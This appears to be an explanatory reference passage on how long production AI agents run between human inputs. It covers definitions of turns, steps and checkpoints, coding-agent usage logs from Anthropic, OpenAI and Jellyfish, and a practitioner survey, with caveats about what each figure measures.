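# How long AI agents run unsupervised in production, and where people place human checkpoints

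## What counts as running unsupervised, and what a human checkpoint is

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. The tools are software functions that do things like read a file, run a command or send a message. Companies now use agents for programming, search, customer service and business operations, and an agent may run for seconds, hours or days before a person next gives it input.

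How long do deployed agents (agents serving real users, in production or in a pilot) run without a person stepping in? And have the people who deploy them agreed on how often someone should approve, redirect or review the work? Both questions are hard to answer, partly because companies use "turn", "checkpoint" and "long-running" in conflicting senses. One small job shows the differences.

### One job, step by step

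A developer tells a coding agent to fix a failing automated test and open a pull request, which is a proposed code change that colleagues review before anyone merges it into the shared code.

The software around the model sends it the instruction and a description of the available tools. The model responds with a message for the user or requests one or more tool calls, each of which is one action by the agent. The software carries out the calls, adds the results to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where it repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call.

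The loop for the failing test might go as follows. It adapts an example from the agent-building kit documentation published by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and adds the pull request.

1. The model asks to run the tests. One fails.
2. It asks to read the source file and the test file.
3. It asks to edit the source file and run the tests again. They all pass.
4. It asks to save the change to a new branch on the shared server, and then to open the pull request.
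5. It writes a short message about the fix. There is no tool call, so the loop ends.

That makes seven tool calls in five steps, where a step is one cycle of the loop. The whole list is one turn, which is everything the agent does between one human input and its next stop. If the developer then asks for a clearer description of the change, a second turn begins in the same session. A session is a series of turns on one piece of work.

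Bolin uses "turn" in this sense, and so does Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. But Anthropic's developer documentation calls each pass through the loop a turn, so by that definition this job took five turns. GitHub's *The agent loop*, part of the documentation for its Copilot agent, also describes one logged turn per model call. So "the agent averaged 20 turns" could mean twenty exchanges with a person or a single, fairly short exchange.

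### Five measures of how long it ran

Run time is the clock time that passes while the agent works. If a job has five steps and each takes 24 seconds, its run time is two minutes. Anthropic measures run time in Claude Code from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, and calls the result an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A faster model shortens run time even if the person delegates as much as before. Splitting the work among several agents also shortens it, while more ambitious requests lengthen it.

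A step count doesn't depend on the model's speed, but it can't be converted into hours, because one step may read a file in a moment and the next may wait forty minutes for a large test suite.

Task length is the time a skilled person would need for the same task. If a competent developer would need 45 minutes to find and fix a bug, the task length is 45 minutes, even if the agent takes several hours. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR (2026), the research organisation whose time horizon figures are the most widely cited, says explicitly that a time horizon is not a run time, though people often read it as one. It adds that when AIs do solve a task, they are usually much faster than humans. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR also warns that its human times are probably too long for experts,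 because the people it times know less about each task than a professional who does similar work every day.

Agent-hours are the summed run time of agents working in parallel. The developer could have three agents try three different fixes at once, as in Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide to repeated agent work. If each agent runs for two minutes, the total is six agent-minutes in two minutes of clock time. The guide also mentions workflows that start hundreds of agents. If 300 agents ran for two minutes each, the total would be ten agent-hours.

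The last measure is how long the process exists. After opening the pull request, the agent might stay available to handle reviewers' comments. If a comment arrives 20 hours later and takes two minutes to handle, the process has existed for 20 hours and worked for four minutes in total. This design is normal. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, a guide to building agents on that company's servers, describes an agent as something that exists all the time and runs now and then. An agent may wait hours or days for a human approval, and the guide's cost comparison assumes agents that are active 1% of the time.

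Osmani (2026), in *Long-running Agents*, finds that engineers use "long-running" in at least three senses: reasoning over many dependent steps, a process that runs for hours or days, and an agent whose identity and memory outlast any single task. He adds that real systems tend to combine them. A statement like "the agent ran for eight hours" is even less precise. The table gives five situations it could describe, using invented numbers and assuming 24 seconds per step.

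| What lasted eight hours | Clock time at work | Longest stretch without human input | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn, from instruction to stop | 8 hours | 8 hours | 1,200 |
| A session in which the developer kept replying | 3 hours | 12 minutes | 450 |
| The task, had a skilled person done it | 40 minutes | 40 minutes | 100 |
| The summed work of 16 parallel agents | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 1,200 |
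| A process that woke every half hour to check a pull request | 13 minutes | 8 hours | 32 |

Most readers will picture the first row when they think of an agent running unsupervised. The agent in the fourth row takes just as many steps, but it would finish them all before a supervisor who planned to check after an hour saw any of them. In the last row, nobody interacted with the agent for eight hours, but it never worked for more than 48 seconds at a time.

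### Unsupervised, autonomous, monitored

An agent runs unsupervised when it has no human input between start and stop. Watching doesn't count as input, so the run is the same length whether the developer read every line as it appeared on the screen or was asleep.

An agent can run unsupervised without having much autonomy. Anthropic uses "autonomy" informally for the degree to which an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight, and treats it as a feature of a whole deployment, shaped by the model, the user's habits and the product. An agent that converts 4,000 files by a fixed recipe can run unsupervised all night and decide almost nothing, so it has less autonomy than one that spends two minutes choosing which bug to fix.

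An unsupervised run may still be monitored automatically the whole time. In Claude Code's auto mode, according to Anthropic, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and risky) reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. The test-fixing agent could finish its job in this mode without the developer approving any actions.

Some automated checks make unsupervised runs longer. With the goal command described in Anthropic's guide, the user sets a condition, such as a target score for a web page. Each time the agent tries to stop, a second model checks whether the condition is met. If it isn't, the agent goes back to work, until it meets the condition or uses up its allowed attempts. This check would count as a human checkpoint only if a person did it.

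### The kinds of human checkpoint

A human checkpoint is a point at which a person approves, redirects or reviews the agent's work. In the tightest arrangement, the person approves each action through an approval prompt, a request to allow one action before it runs. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in manual mode asks for approval before file edits and shell commands (text commands to the operating system). The test-fixing job would bring five prompts, one each for the first test run, the edit, the second test run, the upload of the branch and the pull request. If the developer allows the test command in advance, three remain. LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, also lets the person edit an action before it runs, as well as approve or reject it.

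A person can instead approve a plan. The agent reads the code, writes down what it intends to do, and waits. Once the person approves, the agent may carry out the plan without further prompts. Reviewing the plan lets the developer catch an agent that intends to change the test to suit the broken code, but it won't catch a mistake in a later command, because nobody has seen that command yet.

Sometimes the agent stops on its own to ask something only the developer knows, such as whether the code is wrong or the test is out of date. Bolin points out that the message that ends a turn may be such a question. The timing depends on the model's judgement, and Anthropic concedes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

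When a person interrupts an agent, the person chooses the moment. In Claude Code, they can press Escape, which cancels the current tool call and halts the agent, or type a correction while it keeps running. Anthropic explains that the agent reads the correction once its current tool calls finish, within the same turn. This complicates measuring run time, because a turn timed from start to stop can include a human redirection.

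Review of the finished work comes after the agent has stopped. The pull request in the example is a request for review, and a colleague may well spend half an hour on a change that took the agent two minutes. Usage records can miss this review entirely. Anthropic notes that an agent may appear autonomous to the company when people review its work later, where the company cannot see it.

In the loosest arrangement, people handle only exceptions. For example, the same agent might run every night, repair any failed tests, merge the repairs that pass, and message the developer only after five failed attempts. Anthropic's guide sorts loops by what the person hands over: the checking, the decision to stop, the trigger that starts the work, or the prompt itself. Once the person hands over the prompt too, no human takes part in real time, and the routine runs until someone switches it off.

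One job can combine several of these checkpoints, such as an approved plan, a question halfway through and a review at the end. The interval between checkpoints might be set in minutes, in steps or by type of action, so anyone looking for an agreed interval has to check for all three.

### Saved state, which engineers also call a checkpoint

In software engineering, a checkpoint is usually a stored copy of a program's progress, for which "saved state" is a less confusing name. Osmani gives the standard example of an agent that works through 200 documents in four hours and hits an error on the next one. The agent can resume from there if it has saved state and otherwise starts again from the first document, with no person involved at any stage.

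Anthropic describes checkpoints in Claude Code as copies of the code that the program saves before each user prompt, so that the user can go back to an earlier version. Cloudflare's guide uses the word both for points from which a program can recover after a crash and for an "approval checkpoint", at which a person accepts a plan.

People confuse saved-state checkpoints with human checkpoints because a pause for a human often depends on saved state. When an agent built with LangGraph reaches a point that needs approval, the framework stores the agent's state and waits, indefinitely if necessary. LangChain lists the component that stores the state, the "checkpointer", as a requirement for pausing. Saving state doesn't require a human, though, so an agent can save its state after every step for a week without anyone looking at its work.

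Resuming from saved state can also make an agent repeat an action. After a pause, LangGraph restarts the current block of code from the top, so any action placed before the pause in that block happens again. Similarly, if the server crashes after the agent opens a pull request but before it records having done so, the restarted agent may open a second one. In *Long-Running AI Agent Runtime in 2026*, Dubrov recommends attaching a unique key to every action with an outside effect, so the system can recognise and drop repeats.

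### Read-only, reversible and irreversible actions

How much a missed checkpoint matters depends on what the agent did in the meantime. A read-only agent can retrieve information but cannot change any system. A read-only action, such as opening the two files in the example, also changes nothing. Software generally classifies actions by the tool they use. In Anthropic's developer kit, tools that read and search files count as read-only and can run at the same time, while tools that edit files or run shell commands run one at a time to avoid conflicts. The test run uses a shell command, so the kit treats it as state-changing even if it changes nothing.

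A reversible action changes something that a person can restore with acceptable effort and expense. Editing the source file qualifies, but how easily the edit can be reversed depends on how the agent made it. Claude Code's undo function covers edits that the agent makes with its file-editing tools. Anthropic warns that it does not undo changes made through shell commands or most edits by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts). The developer would then need another copy of the file, such as one in the project's version history. Anthropic offers no undo for changes to remote systems, such as databases and live deployments, and points users to permission settings instead.

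An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect with acceptable effort or expense. Examples include deleting data without a backup and, from Anthropic, sending an email to a customer. People can disagree about what is acceptable. Closing a mistaken pull request takes a second, but colleagues have already received the notification. If someone merges a faulty fix and it goes live in a billing system, restoring the old code is easy, but refunding the customers it overcharged is difficult. In the test-fixing job, everything before the fourth step stays on the developer's machine (unless the tests call live services), so one approval at that step would come before any change that a colleague could see.

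## Usage logs: how long coding agents run between human inputs

Coding agents have the best records of run time, because the companies that sell them also operate the software that starts and ends each turn. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code, but for agents its customers build on its models, it sees only separate requests that it can't reliably link. OpenAI has published a different kind of record for Codex, and several outside groups have also collected logs.

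### How long a turn lasts in Claude Code

In its February 2026 study of interactive Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as steady.

The longest turns did get longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile (the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It has declined somewhat since mid-January, and Anthropic puts it at about 42 minutes elsewhere in the study.

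At one turn in a thousand, a developer who starts 50 turns a day would see a turn of that length about once every 20 working days, or once a month. About 25 of each day's 50 turns would end within 45 seconds.

This calculation assumes an average developer, which probably describes nobody. Someone who regularly hands over large jobs might have a 45-minute turn every afternoon, while most users never have one. Anthropic's percentiles describe turns rather than people, so they don't show how many developers routinely leave the agent alone for that long. They also understate the share of the agent's working time spent in long turns, since one 45-minute turn lasts as long as 60 median turns.

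Anthropic found that the longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases. If better models were the only cause, each release should have brought a jump. Anthropic suggests that regular users were also coming to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work, and that the product itself was improving.

It gives two possible reasons for the decline after mid-January: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work tasks. The newsletter Latent Space reads the same chart as showing a rebound after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

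An influx of new users could also keep the median steady while established users let the agent run longer. If established users' typical turn grew from 45 to 60 seconds while an equal number of newcomers arrived with a typical turn of 30 seconds, the overall median would stay near 45 seconds. Anthropic says it would expect a steady median from a product growing this quickly.

Run time is only a rough proxy for autonomy, partly because it can depend heavily on the model's speed. For example, Anthropic sells a fast mode for Opus 4.6 that produces output 2.5 times as quickly.

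### Turn durations in independent logs

Two sets of logs from outside Anthropic give somewhat higher figures for the longest turns.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. The developers had installed a tool that records their coding agent sessions and links them to the code they eventually keep. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code and the rest from other agents, such as Codex and Cursor. The 99.9th percentile turn lasts almost an hour. The developers all chose to publish their sessions, and the researchers describe them as early adopters, so they may well delegate more than the average user.

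Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* covers Claude Code use in spring 2026 at customers of Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. The median turn lasted one minute, the 95th percentile was 8 minutes, the 99th was 27 minutes and the 99.9th was 94 minutes. (Jellyfish labels this chart as session durations, but the values match the turn durations it reports elsewhere.) At these rates, a developer who starts 50 turns a day would have two or three a day that last more than 8 minutes, and one every other day that lasts more than 27 minutes.

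The one-minute median agrees with Anthropic's 45 seconds better than it appears to, because one minute is the shortest duration Jellyfish's method can produce. Jellyfish records activity by the minute and counts both the first and last minute of a turn.

The gap in the longest turns, 94 minutes against 42 to 45, is harder to explain. Jellyfish's data is a few months newer and comes from companies, many of which have engineering teams that may set larger tasks. But Jellyfish also counts time when the agent is idle, so a 94-minute turn may contain much less than 94 minutes of work. In a small sample of the longest runs, Jellyfish found one agent that had been running for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish, and another that was running a scheduled check every ten minutes and producing no output. Jellyfish attributes the long durations in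 most of the common kinds of feature work at least partly to waiting for tests or outside systems.

Jellyfish also found a stronger connection between run length and model releases than Anthropic did. With Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile stayed between 70 and 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7, it briefly rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and then settled near 90. People may test a new model on unusually long jobs and then return to their normal work, but a few unusual early adopters could also have caused the spike.

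### How much an agent does per prompt

Some studies count the agent's actions instead. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) does this for about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person and the agent go back and forth about four times. Each prompt sets off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes over 100.

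Three independent sources give similar figures for how much work a coding agent does per human prompt. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of the computing load that coding agents create, recorded sessions with Claude Code and Codex and found an average of 11 tool calls in about 8 steps for each user request. Dividing tool calls by prompts in Baumann and colleagues' data gives about 9. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a single software project over 70 days, in which each human prompt led to about 6 "autonomous agent turns", a unit that includes tool calls, plan reviews and consultations between agents.

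| Source | Sessions | Human prompts per session | Agent activity per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | about 400,000 | about 4 | about 10 actions |
| Baumann and colleagues | almost 18,000 | about 13 | about 9 tool calls |
| *TraceLab* | not comparable | more than 9 | about 11 tool calls |
| *Codified Context* | 283 | about 10 | about 6 agent turns |

The third column varies much more than the fourth, partly because a few very large sessions can pull up an average. In *TraceLab*, one session in a hundred has 137 requests or more. Anthropic's figure describes a typical session, and Anthropic's users are a much broader group than the developers in the smaller datasets.

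A coding agent in interactive use usually takes around ten actions between human inputs. That may be enough to find a bug, fix it and test the fix, but an agent would take far more in an eight-hour run.

Claude takes more actions per turn when users leave more of the decisions to it. Anthropic used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about 8 actions per turn when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, compared with about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

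Coding agents do more work per prompt for people who know their subject. A prompt set off about 5 actions in sessions where the user seemed to be a novice at the task, compared with 12 where the user seemed to be an expert. Much of this difference seems to come from the kinds of tasks that experts bring. When Anthropic compared similar work, of similar value, in the same month and with the same family of models, each step up its five-point scale of expertise was associated with only 9% more actions, or about 40% more over the whole scale.

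### Approvals, interruptions and questions

A turn with ten actions could involve ten manual approvals or none. In its February study, Anthropic measured how often users turned on full auto-approval, which lets Claude act without manual approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

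People who trust an agent enough to stop approving its actions can still interrupt it more often, because interrupting partly replaces refusing individual actions. Suppose an agent heads in the wrong direction in one turn out of ten. A user who reviews each action can refuse the first bad one, and no interruption appears in the log. A user with auto-approval has to interrupt to stop the same mistake, so the log shows interruptions in 10% of turns, even though both users corrected the agent equally often.

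Anthropic interprets the pattern to mean, roughly, that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in during the run when something goes wrong.

This explanation is plausible, but the data can't establish it. Anthropic notes that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, which need more input anyway. The figures also include only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study must have averaged about five a day. People who use a tool that heavily probably differed from casual users before they gained any experience with it.

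Users also sometimes interrupt for reasons other than careful supervision. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, the largest group (32%) was users supplying missing technical context or corrections. But 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and another 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users did not interrupt roughly 91% of turns, and the log doesn't show whether they watched those turns closely and saw no problem or were away from the computer.

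The agent can end a run without human input by asking a question. Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while requests for approval before an action accounted for 11%.

Baumann and colleagues, however, report that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification. The two findings may be compatible. In their data, users interrupt 4.5% of turns, so an agent could ask questions somewhat more often than that and still ask none in the great majority of turns. Their logs also include agents from other companies, which may ask less often.

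The most useful finding for placing checkpoints is that users pushed back against the agent's output in 45.7% of turns, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting that it had failed. This was about ten times the rate at which they interrupted it. A language model classified the turns, so the exact percentage is somewhat uncertain, but the difference is large. These developers mostly corrected the agent at the end of a turn, when they could see a result, and only occasionally while it was working.

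Jellyfish Research measures the share of time in which a person is actively involved. Involvement was low, meaning at most 30% of the time, in 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns, but in only 9% of turns below the 90th percentile in length. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because one minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 94-minute one. The share would therefore fall in long turns even if people typed the same amount. Jellyfish also can't distinguish between a person who interrupts the agent and one who gives it more context.

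Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, according to the February study. Over the same period, Claude Code's success rate on internal users' most challenging tasks doubled. Claude judged both how hard the tasks were and whether they had succeeded. These users work at the company that makes the agent, so they are better placed than most to learn what it can handle.

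These figures come mainly from programming, which may be close to a best case for this style of supervision. Developers can run the tests, compare versions and review a change before releasing it. Anthropic expects the move away from approving each action to be slower, or to take a different form, where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

The approval figures are also going out of date. When Anthropic collected them, Claude Code asked for manual approval by default, so users had to take steps to avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by June 2026 that allowed some or all shell commands in advance. 62% had either bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed.

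In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, so new users who didn't change their settings would see few approval prompts. The February comparison between 20% and 40% describes people opting out of the previous default.

### Longer tasks and parallel agents in Codex

OpenAI's Codex records deal less with individual turns than with how much work people hand over. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers people with personal or company accounts and OpenAI's own employees. OpenAI ran the study, and two of the authors are business school academics who worked on it as paid contractors.

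The first measure is task length. A small language model read each request from a random 0.1% sample of personal accounts that let OpenAI train on their data, and estimated the task's length in minutes. Its estimates were meant to exclude waiting time, approvals, software builds and the agent's own run time. In December 2025, 35.4% of active users sent at least one request that the model put at an hour or more, and by May 2026, 70.2% did. For requests of at least eight hours, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%, about a twelvefold increase. (The "nearly tenfold" increase in the paper's abstract is measured from the start of 2026.) A summary of the paper, OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), also reports that 80.6% of users sent a request of more than 30 minutes in May.

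One day-long request in a month is enough for a user to count toward these percentages, so they don't mean that a quarter of all requests were that long. Users who send more requests have more chances to qualify. If 1% of requests are that long, someone who sends 10 a month has about a 10% chance of sending at least one, and someone who sends 40 has about a 33% chance. Part of the increase could therefore come from people using Codex more often, with no change in the typical request.

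The estimates are rough, too. To test the model, Johnston and colleagues gave it 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming website, and compared its estimates with the average time of the five fastest human solvers. The correlation was 0.65, so the model can distinguish easy problems from hard ones. But Codeforces problems are self-contained puzzles, so this is weak evidence that the model can recognise eight hours of work in a large company codebase. In its summary, OpenAI calls the thresholds directional rather than exact.

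These figures measure task length, not how long the agent worked on such requests. The paper also reports that the first turn in a thread is more than twice as likely as the fourth to call for work that would take a person over an hour, so users seem to hand over most of a job at the start and then ask for smaller changes.

The second measure is how many agents a person runs at once. In the week before June 11, 2026, 63.9% of personal users and 67.4% of company users never had turns in different threads overlap for more than 30 seconds. At OpenAI, only 10.7% of users ran one agent at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more together at some point. For these employees, turn length is a poor guide to how closely they supervise any one agent. Someone who runs five agents and checks one every ten minutes, in rotation, sees each agent only every 50 minutes.

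The third measure is total run time per day. OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent turns in an average day. This total counts overlapping turns separately. Three agents working around the clock would produce 72 agent-hours, but so would 144 half-hour turns, so the figure doesn't show that any single agent worked for 71 hours, or even one hour, without human input. OpenAI's summary gives "more than 60 hours" for the same group.

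The researchers' counting method also affects the total. They include gaps of up to 30 minutes between an agent's responses and exclude longer ones, which often mean the agent is paused or waiting for the user. An agent that waits 25 minutes for a test suite therefore counts as active the whole time, and one that waits 25 minutes for a person to answer may too. The researchers also assign a turn's entire run time to the day it began, so a job that starts at 11 p.m. and runs until morning adds its full length to the first day.

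The median OpenAI employee had Codex turns running for a total of 2.5 hours on June 11. This is also a sum, possibly of dozens of short turns. It is probably a better indication of normal heavy use than the 71 hours, although OpenAI is not a typical workplace. Its staff have no usage limits and know the models unusually well, and some of them build the product. Total daily run time was substantially lower outside OpenAI. At the 99th percentile, it grew by about 25% among company users and 50% among personal users over the period studied, compared with nearly 88% at OpenAI since early April.

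### Interventions in OpenAI's research work

Newer data covers only OpenAI's research organisation. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026, counting a workday as eight hours. That is almost 25 agent-hours for each day a person works. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than humans.

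Like the 71 hours, this is a sum over many agents. It is also an average across an organisation where use of agents is very uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing per day at OpenAI's public prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A few people running many agents could account for much of the 3.1, so the typical researcher is probably well below that.

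In the same publication, OpenAI grouped agents' work for its researchers by estimated task length. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI says agents still need significant human steering, especially as tasks become more complex.

An automated classifier, itself an agent, judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI excluded every task whose outcome the classifier marked as uncertain, and its chart of success rates over time also omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It is much harder to tell whether an agent chose a sensible experiment than whether a broken program now runs. If open-ended research tasks tend to have uncertain outcomes and also need more steering, excluding uncertain outcomes will make agents look more independent than they are.

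The figure also covers only successful tasks. If a researcher rescues a stuck agent, the task counts as a success with an intervention, but if nobody notices and the agent fails, the task is left out. We can't tell from the figure how many tasks would have failed without help, since some researchers may have stepped in to save time or because they had changed their minds about what they wanted.

It also doesn't give the interval between checkpoints. An agent might finish a six-hour task in 40 minutes with one correction after the first ten minutes, while another might work on a similar task for five hours and receive its only correction near the end. Both count as a successful task with at least one intervention. The data does show that people still stepped in partway through a good deal of this work, even though the company has strong reasons to let its agents run and the group uses them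 very heavily.

### Runs that no person starts

Most of these studies focus on interactive use, in which a person types a prompt and can watch the agent work. Companies also start agents from scripts, on schedules or in response to events such as a failed build. These automated runs probably include some of the longest unsupervised stretches, since a scheduled agent that works through the night may have no human input.

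Anthropic excluded non-interactive use from its June study, though it acknowledges that such use is a substantial share of activity. Johnston and colleagues also excluded turns that ran as part of a batch script from their run times. Jellyfish Research says that its telemetry doesn't directly identify how someone started a session and that it hasn't tried to infer this. Some automated runs seem to be mixed in with its interactive ones, judging by the agent that woke every ten minutes to run a check.

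Leaving these runs out could bias the estimates in either direction. Scheduled agents may work for hours overnight before anyone checks the results, in which case the interactive logs understate how long agents run unsupervised. But many scheduled jobs are small and repetitive, and including them might lower the median further. Anthropic says developing a way to measure non-interactive use is a priority for future research.

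## Surveys and interviews: how many steps deployed agents take

The usage logs mostly cover programming. Companies also use agents to process insurance claims, answer employees' questions and investigate outages, but they seldom publish logs of that work, so researchers have asked the people who build the agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams. The researchers, from UC Berkeley, Stanford, the University of Illinois, IBM Research and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, presented the study at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026.

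People usually quote the study for its estimate that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person has to intervene. That estimate is a weak basis for an agreed checkpoint interval, mainly because the sample was small and because of how the question was worded.

### Who answered, and when

The survey ran from July 28 to October 29, 2025. Pan and colleagues advertised it at an agent summit, a meetup on agents in production and a research retreat, and through LinkedIn, Discord and X. They let respondents decide what counted as an agent. Anyone who had built several had to pick either the one they knew best or the one closest to full production.

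Of the 306 respondents, 294 had helped build at least one agent, but only 111 said how far along theirs was. The main results use the 86 responses that described an agent in production or in a pilot with a controlled group of users. Some colleagues may have described the same agent, so the 86 responses may cover fewer than 86 agents. All the questions were optional, so the counts for individual questions are smaller. Sixty people answered the question about steps, 31 the one about evaluation methods and 27 the one about delays.

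The interviews ran from mid-April to November 2025. Pan and colleagues found the teams through their own professional networks and through talks at technical events. Fourteen of the 20 agents were in full production and six were in late pilots. Fifteen of the organisations were large or well established.

All this favours people who deployed an agent and who go to AI events, and the researchers acknowledge that their data leans toward successful deployments and experienced practitioners. The survey was for builders, so companies that bought a finished agent from a supplier are largely missing.

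All the interviews also took place before most of the models now in use were released, including Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which appear in the Jellyfish logs. Many of the agents must have been designed around even older models, since a team has to build, test and pilot an agent before it reaches production. The conference version came out in 2026 with the same survey data, so a citation dated 2026 can make the figure look newer than it is.

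### How firm the 68% is

The study reports that, among 60 answers, 68% of agents (about 41) take at most ten steps and 47% (about 28) take fewer than five. That leaves roughly 13 agents that take between five and ten steps and 19 that take more than ten.

If the 60 were a random sample of deployed agents, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 / 60) ≈ 0.118

or about 12 percentage points either way. The true share could then plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 80%. For the 47% figure, the margin is about 13 points, which gives a range of 34% to 60%.

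The sample wasn't random, and the formula doesn't correct for that. It also leaves out the 26 people with deployed agents who skipped the question. If all 26 of their agents ran for more than ten steps, 48% of the 86 agents stopped within ten. If all 26 stopped within ten, the share would be 78%. It's reasonable to say that most of the agents in this group stopped within ten steps, but saying that two-thirds of production agents do would overstate the result.

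The survey also counts each agent once, however many users it has. Among the 35 respondents who reported user numbers, 43% had hundreds of users, while 26% had between tens of thousands and over a million a day. The 68% is therefore a share of agents, and the share of all the work that agents do could be very different.

Pan and colleagues write "at most 10 steps" in the abstract but "fewer than 10" in the body of the conference version. The abstract is right, because the questionnaire offered "Ten or fewer" as an answer. The difference matters because ten is an obvious cap for a team to choose, and an agent with that cap belongs in the 68% only under the abstract's wording.

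### What counted as a step

Pan and colleagues asked how many "steps or cycles" the agent runs until "user input", but didn't define a step in the question. A diagram in the paper's appendix divides a task into subtasks and subtasks into steps, which are the agent's individual actions, but respondents could easily have counted something else, such as model calls or workflow stages.

The test-fixing job from the start of this reference took five cycles of the loop and seven tool calls, but someone who thinks in stages might count three steps: find the bug, fix it, submit the fix. Counting stages would put the job in the "fewer than five" group instead of between five and ten. The counting method could also change whether a deployment falls above or below ten steps, because some of the interviewed teams run workflows with more than 20 subtasks.

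The term "user input" is an even bigger problem, because it covers both a new question and an approval. Suppose an employee asks an HR assistant how much parental leave they can take. The assistant searches the policy documents, reads one, answers, and waits for the next question. That is about three steps until user input, though nobody intervened or limited what the assistant could do. An agent that stops after three steps to get a manager's approval would produce the same survey answer.

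So the 68% combines agents that people hold back with agents whose jobs are simply short, and there is no way to separate them from the published figures. (The user could also be another piece of software, but this probably makes little difference, since 93% of the deployed agents serve people.)

The result also conflicts less with the coding logs than it seems to. *TraceLab* recorded about eight steps per user request in Claude Code and Codex. A respondent describing one of those products would have chosen "ten or fewer" if they went by its average, but a much higher number if they went by its longest runs. The survey therefore doesn't show that agents in other industries are supervised much more closely than coding agents.

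It also doesn't show how long the agents worked in clock time. The nearest evidence is how long people are willing to wait. In the survey, 66% of teams allowed response times of minutes or longer. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams could tolerate long processing times, and five of those ran their agents entirely in the background. Some teams collected requests and processed them hourly or overnight.

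An agent can take few steps per task and still run for hours unsupervised. If an agent handles 2,000 insurance claims overnight and takes eight steps on each, its builder could truthfully answer "ten or fewer", even though the agent would have taken 16,000 steps before anyone looked at the results.

### Why teams keep runs short

Teams said in interviews that they limited steps because of the complexity of the problem, unpredictable planning and delay. Pan and colleagues trace most of this to reliability. When 29 people with deployed agents ranked their challenges, 11 put core technical performance first and only one put governance first. Core technical performance includes reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more users.

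An agent that plans unpredictably may handle the same request differently each time. If it chooses among three sensible actions at every step, a three-step job has 27 possible routes, which a team can read through, but a ten-step job has 59,049, which it can only sample. Three of the interviewed teams struggled to add their agents to the automated tests they already used for ordinary software, partly because the agents' behaviour varied from run to run.

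Each step also adds delay, so teams commonly set a hard limit on steps or model calls, typically by rule of thumb. Delay matters a great deal for voice agents, which have to keep up with a conversation. It probably matters less for most other agents, since only 4 of 27 respondents said it was serious enough to block deployment or become the top priority afterwards, and 16 called it a marginal problem. A limit set for speed is also weak evidence of how much the team trusts the agent, because an agent that reaches the limit may just return what it has without involving anyone.

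The reason that seems hardest to fix is that teams often can't tell whether the agent was right. If they don't know how often it goes wrong within ten steps, they have little basis for allowing it fifty. Compilers and test suites can check a coding agent's work, but the insurance team gets its real feedback from financial losses and delayed approvals for patients, which arrive slowly and are hard to use in an automated test. Building a test set by hand is also slow. One team spent months writing about 40 scenarios with known solutions and needed another six months to reach roughly 100. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no such set and relied on things like user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between live versions.

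The much-quoted figure that 74% of deployed agents depend on human evaluation comes from 31 answers. It covers any arrangement in which people inspect or test the agent's output, including during development, so it doesn't mean that people approve the actions of 74% of agents beforehand.

### What the interviewed teams built

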